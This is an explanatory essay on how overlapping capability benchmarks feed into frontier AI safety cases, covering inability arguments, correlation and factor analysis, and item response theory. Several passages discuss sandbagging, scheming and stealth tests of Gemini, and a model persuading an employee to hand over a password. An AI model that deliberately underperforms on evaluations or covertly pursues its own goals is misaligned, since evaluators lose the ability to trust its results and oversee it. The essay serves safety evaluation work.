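# Combining overlapping AI capability benchmarks in safety cases

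## What do capability benchmarks contribute to a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars. Since 2024, researchers, AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the evidence in these cases comes from capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that measure what a model can do. A developer usually runs several benchmarks on related skills, and the results partly repeat one another. If the overlap is large, five low scores may provide barely more evidence than one, and a developer who treats them as independent will claim more confidence than the tests support.

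The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. In the paper's sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope includes a margin for one year of improvement in prompting and surrounding software, after which the developer has to write a new case. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise, so a missing or ambiguous test result counts against release.

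### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many AI safety cases follow the Claims Arguments Evidence layout. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that leads from the facts to the claim.

Suppose the developer of a model, M, claims that it cannot attack a company network unaided, and has run five tests. Two are sets of multiple-choice questions about software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let attackers into a program. M answers 84% of one set correctly and 79% of the other. Two are sets of short capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a small system to find a hidden string of text. M solves 18 of 40 exercises in one set and 12 of 30 in the other. The last test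 is a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 25 steps, and M has not got past step nine in ten attempts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists real cyber benchmarks of similar kinds, from question sets and capture-the-flag exercises to simulated ranges with attacks of many steps.

Two kinds of argument connect M's scores to the claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls them decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts. For example, to attack a network, M would have to find a vulnerability, exploit it, and move from one machine to the next. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. Benchmarks are used for substitution, so that "M is poor at exploiting vulnerabilities" becomes "M did poorly on these exercises". Decomposition needs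 a side-claim that the list of parts is complete, and substitution needs one that the exercises resemble real conditions. A specific reason to doubt either step is called a defeater. One defeater the paper lists is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks on which the model happens to do badly.

### The inability argument

M's developer argues that the system lacks the capability to cause a given harm. This is called an inability argument, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version. A red team, made up of specialists who play the attacker, lists the strategies that users or the model itself could use to cause the harm if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks to stand in for the dangerous act, which nobody can safely test. The developer trains the model on these tasks, shows that it still fails, and argues that such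 training reliably brings out an ability if the model has it. The argument also depends on the model staying incapable for as long as it is in use, and on the red team being roughly as inventive as real attackers.

Once a model has the capability, the developer needs a different argument, and Clymer and colleagues describe three. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards such as monitoring would stop the model from causing the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisors that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expect this last kind to matter only for much more powerful systems.

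Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases give too much weight to testing. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the justification. This is a fair criticism of safety cases that begin only when the finished model is evaluated. Benchmarks are still necessary because, as Lee and colleagues observe, developers do not specify a model's capabilities line by line. They discover them after training, which requires tests.

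Inability arguments also weaken as models improve. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark released in July 2024. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its task of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation removes the low score on which the inability argument relied, though it does not show that a model is dangerous. M's question sets are already close to saturation. Its scores of 84% and 79% give almost no support to the claim that M cannot attack a network, so that claim depends mainly on the exercises and the simulation.

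### From a score to a claim about harm

Four inferences separate M's score sheet from a conclusion about harm:

score → performance on the task type → underlying capability → capability in real use → harm

The first step is statistical, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for it: the test items are independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they are drawn independently from one population of tasks; and there are enough of them. M's samples are small. Solving 18 of 40 exercises is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 60%. Ten failures on the simulated network, even if the attempts were independent, cannot exclude a success rate of one in four at the 95% level, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Leaked questions are less of a concern here because they raise scores,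 which makes an inability claim harder to defend.

Moving from performance to capability is harder, because high and low scores both have several possible explanations. A test's construct is the capability its designers want to measure, as distinct from the score. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which the same observations fit several generalisations that give different predictions for the next case. Success on a set of legal questions fits both "this model reasons well about law" and "this model recognises familiar kinds of legal question". Similarly, M may stop at step nine because it cannot plan a long attack, because the software around it does not retain earlier steps, or because it is holding back.

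The developer therefore has to assume adequate elicitation, meaning prompting, tools and training that bring out the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to keep improving all three until further effort yields little. Even then, an attacker may have something better, such as a private collection of vulnerabilities to train on. Separately, the assumption could fail because the model deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) thought that developers might be able to justify their elicitation when the concern is human misuse, for instance by giving evaluators far more access than users get. They saw no way to justify it for harm that a model causes on its own. M's developer has made a claim about this second kind of harm, since "unaided" means without a human attacker.

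Proxy tasks require a further assumption. In Barnett and Thiergart's strict version, a model that fails the proxy must be unable to do the dangerous task. This assumption is false if the model has another way to do that task. If M could persuade an employee to hand over a password, it might enter a company network without exploiting any software flaws, so failing the exercises would not show that it was unable to get in.

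Whether a measured capability carries over to real use depends on what the developer tested and what it releases. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It based this on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that DeepMind had mostly tested the base model's stealth in isolation, while a deployed model works with tools and other software that could supply part of the missing ability. They judged that the same results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked robust stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only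 weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment.

The final inference, to harm, assumes that the developer has thought of every serious route to harm and has set the capability threshold correctly. This threshold is the level at which a developer says that further safeguards are needed. Goemans and colleagues define theirs by comparison with people, requiring that the model not raise a technical non-expert to the standard of a cybersecurity apprentice. Applying this threshold requires measuring how both groups do on the same tasks without the model's help. DeepMind's case set its threshold for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, on the theory that a less stealthy model would not get past ordinary oversight. The reviewers objected that harm can occur without concealment, citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software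 update disabled 8.5 million Windows machines.

Suppose the developer supports each of these assumptions with a separate study. Reynolds argues that this is still not enough, and puts the point in a formula:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two neighbouring inferences, $\mathrm{Warr}$ means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for the intended use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the longer inference that combines them. Good evidence for each inference does not guarantee good evidence for the combined one. For example, one study might show that AI models' scores on short exercises predict their results in hacking competitions, and another that people who win such competitions make good professional intruders. Even if both studies were correct, M's developer could not combine their findings, because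 the second study is about humans rather than AI models.

### Why developers run several tests, and what the tests share

The best reason for running several benchmarks is that no single one covers the whole path from a model's capability to real damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides this path into measurable steps. Its application to hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), selects the most relevant indicator for each factor, such as a coding benchmark for writing malware, and favors benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. Question sets are cheap and quick to repeat but far from a real attack, while a simulated network is closer to one but allows few attempts. A second benchmark also offers some protection if the first is faulty, provided that the two do not share the fault.

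Tests can overlap by sharing questions, measuring the same capability, using the same method, or depending on the same assumption.

Benchmarks overlap most clearly when they share questions. Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and Goemans and colleagues suggest it as a source for a developer's own test suite. A developer who took tasks from Cybench and also reported a Cybench score would count those tasks twice.

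Tests with different questions can still measure the same capability. Nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file before it could finish its task. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the eleven tests amount to about three distinct ones.

Tests that share a method can fail in the same way, even if they measure different capabilities. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, finding a vulnerability and exploiting one are separate skills with separate suites, but both suites consist of capture-the-flag challenges. These are scored only on whether the model found the hidden string, so a model that nearly solved the challenges in both suites would score the same as one that made no progress.

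A shared assumption is the hardest overlap to see, because the tasks don't reveal it. DeepMind's stealth and situational awareness tests use different tasks and measure different constructs, but low scores on either are informative only if Gemini performed as well as it could. DeepMind listed possible sandbagging as a weakness of each branch, and the reviewers found no measure against it in either. Adding more varied tasks would not have helped, because their scores would have depended on the same assumption.

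M's five tests overlap in all four ways:

| What the tests share | Where it occurs in M's evidence | What one fault would do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Both question sets include the same 60 questions from a public list of vulnerabilities | A wrong answer key for those questions distorts two scores |
| Capability | Both exercise sets consist mainly of attacks on websites | A weakness peculiar to websites lowers two scores and looks like a general lack of skill |
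| Method | The exercises and the simulated network run M inside the same agent software | A memory bug in that software lowers three scores |
| Assumption | All five scores are informative only if M did its best | Sandbagging can lower all five |

Some of this overlap is useful. If two tests measure the same capability by different methods and agree, an error in either method is less likely to explain the result. M's exercises and its simulated network could provide this check if they ran on different software. The developer would first have to establish that they measure the same capability, and similar names or similar-looking tasks are weak evidence of that.

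## How can we tell whether two benchmarks measure the same capability?

The developer needs scores from many models to see whether those that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other. M's scores alone are not enough, because solving 45% of one exercise set and 40% of the other is consistent with either a single skill or two separate skills at a similar level. Correlation is the usual measure of agreement between two benchmarks. It is 1 when they agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other.

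Psychologists look for convergent evidence, which is agreement between tests of the same capability, and discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement, or none, between tests of different capabilities. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of mathematics. A model that scores above average on one mathematics benchmark should score above average on another. But if mathematics scores agree no more with each other than with scores on geography or history trivia, the benchmarks may be measuring only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

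### Separating the capability from the method

Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. To separate these explanations, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure each of several traits by each of several methods. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) take three checs from this design in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of the same trait should correlate strongly even if their methods differ, and more strongly than tests of different traits. Tests that share only a method should not correlate more than otherwise expected.

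Suppose M's developer collects many models' scores on four tests. Two are about finding vulnerabilities, one with multiple-choice questions and one with practical exercises. The other two are about moving from one machine to the next, again with questions and with exercises. The tests turn out to form two pairs, with correlations of 0.9 within each pair and 0.3 between them:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
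|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Test 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Test 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Test 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

How to interpret these numbers depends on which tests form the pairs. If tests 1 and 2 are the two tests of finding vulnerabilities, the developer has good evidence of two distinct skills. If they are the two question sets, the same numbers mean that scores depend mainly on whether a model has to answer questions or do practical work. M's actual evidence does not allow this comparison because its two exercise sets share both a method and a subject, website attacks. A high correlation between them could come from either.

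### Finding groups with factor analysis

Four tests have only six correlations, and the pairs are easy to see. Forty tests have 780. Factor analysis is a way of finding groups in a table of that size. It looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations. Kearns writes the basic model as

$$x = Lf + e$$

For each AI model, $x$ is its list of test scores and $f$ is its level on each factor. The table $L$ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and $e$ is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain. Two tests of the same capability should both have high loadings on the same factor, and a test of something else should have a low loading on it. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher estimates every loading from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand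 which tests belong together and sets some loadings to zero accordingly.

A closely related method, principal component analysis, is simple enough to do by hand on the table above. If the developer rescales each test to a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. The first component weights all four tests equally, and its variance is the sum of any row, which is 1 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.5, or 62.5% of the total. The second component contrasts the two pairs and has a variance of 1 + 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.3, or 32.5%. The last two components reflect small differences within the pairs and account for 2.5% each.

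Principal components mix the variance that tests share with the variance specific to each test. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) prefers factor analysis because validity concerns what tests share. In the example, a tenth of each test's variance is specific to that test. When this is removed, the two factors have variances of 2.4 and 1.2, so the first accounts for two-thirds of the shared variance and the second for one-third.

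The first component's 62.5% share of the variance is not enough to establish one dominant capability. Four tests that did not form pairs, but all correlated 0.5 with one another, would produce the same figure, since 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 is also 2.5. The two cases differ in the second component, which has 32.5% of the variance when the tests form pairs and 12.5% when they do not. A researcher therefore needs a rule for how many factors to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, repeats the calculation on random numbers and keeps only the factors that are larger than chance would produce. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in language models' scores and another that found eight, and thinks the number depends on the rule as much as on the data.

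### General capability as a confounder

AI models differ enormously in overall strength, and a stronger model tends to do better on almost everything. This alone can make unrelated tests agree. Let $A$ be a test of hacking and $B$ a test of organic chemistry, and suppose that each correlates 0.9 with general capability, $g$:

$$A = 0.9g + u_A, \qquad B = 0.9g + u_B$$

All the scores have a variance of 1, and the remainders $u_A$ and $u_B$ are unrelated to $g$ and to each other. The correlation between the two tests is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although they share only their dependence on $g$. Someone who saw only this correlation might conclude that hacking and chemistry are the same skill.

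If the developer can measure general capability, it can calculate how far the tests agree among models of equal strength. This is called the partial correlation:

$$r_{AB\cdot g} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{Ag}\,r_{Bg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Ag}^2)(1-r_{Bg}^2)}}$$

In the example, the partial correlation is zero. If the tests had correlated 0.9 instead of 0.81, it would be 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, and the developer would have some reason to think that the tests share something more specific than $g$. The correction depends on how well $g$ is measured. If the developer calculates $g$ mostly from programming benchmarks, controlling for it will also remove part of any programming skill that the two tests have in common.

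A correlation that comes from general capability also depends on developers training their models on broadly similar data. The equations predict that a model two standard deviations above average in general capability will be 1.8 standard deviations above average on both tests. If its developer had removed chemistry from the training data, its chemistry score could be far below average while its hacking score stayed the same. A small model trained intensively on hacking could be good at breaking into networks but poor at chemistry and most other things, so it would be wrong to infer from its low general scores that it could not hack. One such model among fifty might barely change the correlation, so an evaluator who looked only at the correlation could miss it.

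Kearns also doubts that AI models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the set of models changes quickly. A correlation calculated on last year's models is therefore weak evidence about a new model with unusual training.

### How strongly do real benchmarks overlap?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Its models are now old, with Llama 3 70B among the strongest, but the design is still useful. The paper collected scores for 26 chat models and 27 base models, which are not yet trained to follow instructions, on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It used the first principal component of these scores as its measure of general capability. This component explained 70.8% of the variance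 among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The paper then compared the chat models' ranking on this component with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
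| MT-Bench | Its answers suit human preferences | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated 0.675 with one another on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

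The last row matters most for an inability argument. WMDP is a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Its negative correlation means that this knowledge increased with general capability. A low level of hacking knowledge in one of these models therefore added little to the fact that the model was weak overall. The corresponding figure for biology was −0.875. If general capability were the only thing that the biology and cybersecurity questions had in common, they would still correlate at roughly 0.86 × 0.875, or 0.75. (The multiplication is approximate here, because Ren and colleagues correlated rankings.)

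Benchmarks overlap at least as much when the models are newer. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates every model in the same way. The snapshot had 421 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, and parallel analysis retained only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result, a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in 10 benchmarks across 156 models. Those scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

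Part of this agreement arises because newer models are better. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Zhu then removed the effect of release date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. In a version with three factors, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had decided in advance that a fall of at least 15 percentage points would count as confirmation, so the paper reported the 14.9-point fall as a failure. The uncertainty is a bigger problem than the near miss, because the 95% interval ran from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. We therefore can't tell much from these data about how much of the overlap comes from release date.

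Kearns similarly corrected for model size, using 19 groups of tasks from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size and release date are imperfect stand-ins for general capability, and we can't tell from either correction whether the remaining correlation comes from specific shared skills.

Replacing all these benchmarks with one overall score would still be a mistake. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, did not form a factor of their own. But when Zhu withheld each in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, three factors did slightly better than a simple average, explaining about 81% of the variance against 77%. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu points out that 96 configurations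 are few for detecting an additional factor. A developer could not use this kind of result to argue that a separate hacking test was unnecessary.

Desai and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to a wider range of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks, four because they were saturated and four because of problems with the answer format. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" correlated about as strongly with those labelled "knowledge" as with one another, and an analysis of individual questions gave much the same result. The method was able to detect differences, since it clearly separated benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests from those that test whether it refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second.

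A benchmark's format often mattered more than the concept it tested. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they classified format only by whether another AI model graded the test, sharing a concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

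They also found that some benchmarks had misleading names. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

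Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general capability, so reasoning and knowledge might separate more clearly among models of equal strength. They also included only tasks that a model completes in a single reply. M's exercises and simulated network require many actions in sequence, so the study provides little evidence about whether such tests agree.

### Stating the expected relations in advance

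Statistics can reveal that two tests belong together, but researchers still have to say which tests should belong together and why. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a stated set of expected relations between capabilities and their tests. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, turns this into a procedure for language models, with reasoning as the example:

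1. Define the network before building any test. The researcher lists the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, and states how reasoning should relate to other capabilities. Freiesleben starts from a well-supported theory of human abilities, on which reasoning should go with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Its questions should represent the task and be independent of the models tested, and it should agree with other benchmarks of the same task. If developers will use the score to predict some practical outcome, they need to check that it does.
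3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, calculate it for all the models on a leaderboard, and check whether the expected relations appear.
4. Where they do not, revise either the benchmarks or the network.

Benchmark designers often don't clearly define what they want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, using 29 expert reviewers. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were for contested ideas, such as "harmlessness", that have many possible meanings or no clear one. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena, which is the minimum needed for convergent evidence. Without a definition, a low correlation between two benchmarks is hard to interpret. Two tests of "hacking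 ability" may disagree because one is faulty, or because one designer meant knowledge of vulnerabilities and the other meant the ability to exploit them. High correlations also mean little if the construct itself is incoherent, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out.

Zhu's results suggest that the network also needs more precise predictions than those in Freiesleben's example. If nearly all benchmarks correlate positively, a prediction that reasoning will correlate with working memory is almost certain to succeed, and a prediction that reasoning will be independent of something else will usually fail. Researchers could test the network better by predicting which correlations will remain after controlling for general capability, and roughly how large they will be.

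Freiesleben defends the network account against two other accounts of validity. On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues put forward in 2004, a test is valid only if the capability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Research into models' internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. A defender of the causal account could say that a capability is just the behaviour. But one kind of behaviour does not generally cause another, so this leaves only a network of associations. The defender could also stop attributing capabilities to models, but Freiesleben considers this too strict because talking about capabilities helps people describe and predict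 what models do.

On the inferential account, associated with Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this makes validity very broad, since it includes even the ethical consequences of using a test, and gives little help in working out what the test measures. He adds that Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs need nomological networks. The objection is weaker for safety cases, where the whole argument is about whether a score justifies a decision. M's developer needs a network to explain what the exercises measure, and an inferential argument to explain why that is relevant to releasing M.

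Borsboom objects to the network approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben concedes that correlations do not establish a cause, but answers that any real causal structure will produce systematic correlations, so a network has to fit the data before anyone should accept it. If there is no such structure, he argues, a good fit still partly justifies using words like "reasoning" about language models. This is a reasonable defence of correlations for rejecting bad benchmarks. It is less help to a developer who wants to rely on a good fit, because general capability can produce many of the same correlations.

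Developers can get causal evidence more easily than psychologists can, because they can retrain the model they are testing. The standard inability argument already requires M's developer to train a copy of M on the proxy tasks. The developer could then run every other test on that copy. If training on website exercises helps the copy get further through the simulated network but leaves its chemistry score unchanged, the exercises and the network probably draw on a common skill. But the copy might only have learned to use the agent software that both tests share. The developer could check this by repeating the simulation with different software.

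## Can several benchmarks be put on one scale?

Correlations show which benchmarks rank models in a similar order. From correlations alone, M's developer can't predict a score on one test from a score on another, or tell whether M is stronger than a rival model that took different tests. Both require a common scale on which every model and every test has a position. Item response theory, a statistical model, provides one by estimating test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of test questions together. The GRE and GMAT, two American admission exams, use it to compare candidates who did not all answer the same questions.

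### How item response theory works

In a widely used version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The discrimination, $a$, sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. A test-taker one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if $a$ is 2, but only a 62% chance if $a$ is 0.5.

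A computer estimates the difficulty of each question and the strength of each model by finding the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. Questions that only strong models get right are rated as difficult, and models are rated as stronger for getting difficult questions right. A new model then needs to answer only some of the questions to be placed on the scale.

Some questions are much more useful than others for finding that position. The information a question carries about a model is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. If the model has a 99% chance, the question carries about 4% as much information as it would at 50%.

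Which exercises a model solves also matters. Suppose M and a second model each solve 18 of 40 exercises. M solves the 18 easiest, while the second model fails ten of those and solves ten much harder ones. The second model's answers would be improbable at any level of ability, so an evaluator would have reason to look for a software fault, leaked solutions or deliberate failure.

### From questions to whole benchmarks

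Many benchmarks come without public results for individual questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore applied almost the same equation to average scores on whole benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

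$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the difficulty and slope of benchmark $b$. For example, suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 150. For a model with a capability of 145, the curve's input is 0.2 × (145 − 150) = −1, which gives an expected score of 27%. For a model with a capability of 155, the input is +1 and the expected score is 73%.

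Two models that took different benchmarks can be compared through other models that took both. Suppose model X has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 73%, while model Y has taken only a hard one and scored 27%. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, the third model's capability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the difficulties are 20 points apart. If we set them at 130 and 150, X has a capability of 135 and Y has 145. Y is therefore the stronger model despite its lower score, and we would expect X to score only about 5% on the hard benchmark. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the calculation needs several models that took both benchmarks and have different capability levels.

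In the data from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models with scores on several benchmarks link easier tests to harder ones. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and 7% on a mock competition exam. GPT-5 scored 87% on the same exam and 25% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. These links let the index compare GPT-5, at 150, with Llama 2 7B, at 98, even though Llama's only score in the data is 17% on GSM8K and GPT-5 has no GSM8K score.

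Slopes vary a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability gain needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

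*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard separates models well only within a narrow range of ability. Mixing easy and hard questions widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

### What the index covers and predicts

Ho and colleagues' dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives a later count of 41 benchmarks. The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and for other models reports a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported a new record of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 160 in a list of 198 models. This lead is small because one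 point changes the expected score by at most five percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2.

The best outside check on the index uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation. Individual benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

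These are good results for such a simple model, but they partly reflect release date, as do the correlations between benchmarks. Two measures of progress will agree across several years of releases even if neither distinguishes well between models released in the same month. A safety case usually concerns one new model, so accuracy in comparing models released around the same time matters more than accuracy across years.

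### What a safety case gains

With a common scale, M's developer can compare M's real score with a predicted one. Suppose M's capability is 155 based on its other benchmarks, and M's first set of exercises has the same slope and difficulty as the invented benchmark above. We would expect M to solve about 29 of the 40 exercises. It solved 18, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Before using the score in an inability argument, the developer has to rule out faulty agent software and sandbagging.

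If M's other benchmarks had instead put it at 149, its expected score would be 45%, which is what it got. The developer would then learn little about M's hacking ability from the exercises that it could not have guessed from M's general capability. In either case, the developer has to calculate the prediction without using the exercise score, because otherwise a low score would lower the prediction it is compared with. The same kind of comparison can help expose developers who report only favourable results.

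A common scale does not remove the problem of overlap. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone splits one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the method effectively doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. M's two question sets share 60 questions, and the index would count both scores in full. Epoch's current method also treats each score as a separate observation, so repeated evidence will make the uncertainty range look narrower than it should be.

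Tests so hard that almost every model scores near zero are also a problem, because the data lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. M has never completed the simulated network attack, which puts a rough upper limit on its capability at the task but doesn't show how far below that limit it is. Epoch includes a model in the index only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

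### A specialist can hide in an average

One number per model is enough only if models that are equally strong overall are also about equally strong at each skill. Ho and colleagues looked for exceptions by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different skills. They also cite Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found a second component, which he named "Claudiness", that combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

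Some benchmark scores in Epoch's data are far from what one would expect from the model's index value. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model built for programming, solved 35% of GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, while MPT-7B, an older general model, solved 9%. Yet MPT-7B has the higher index value, at 94 compared with about 85.

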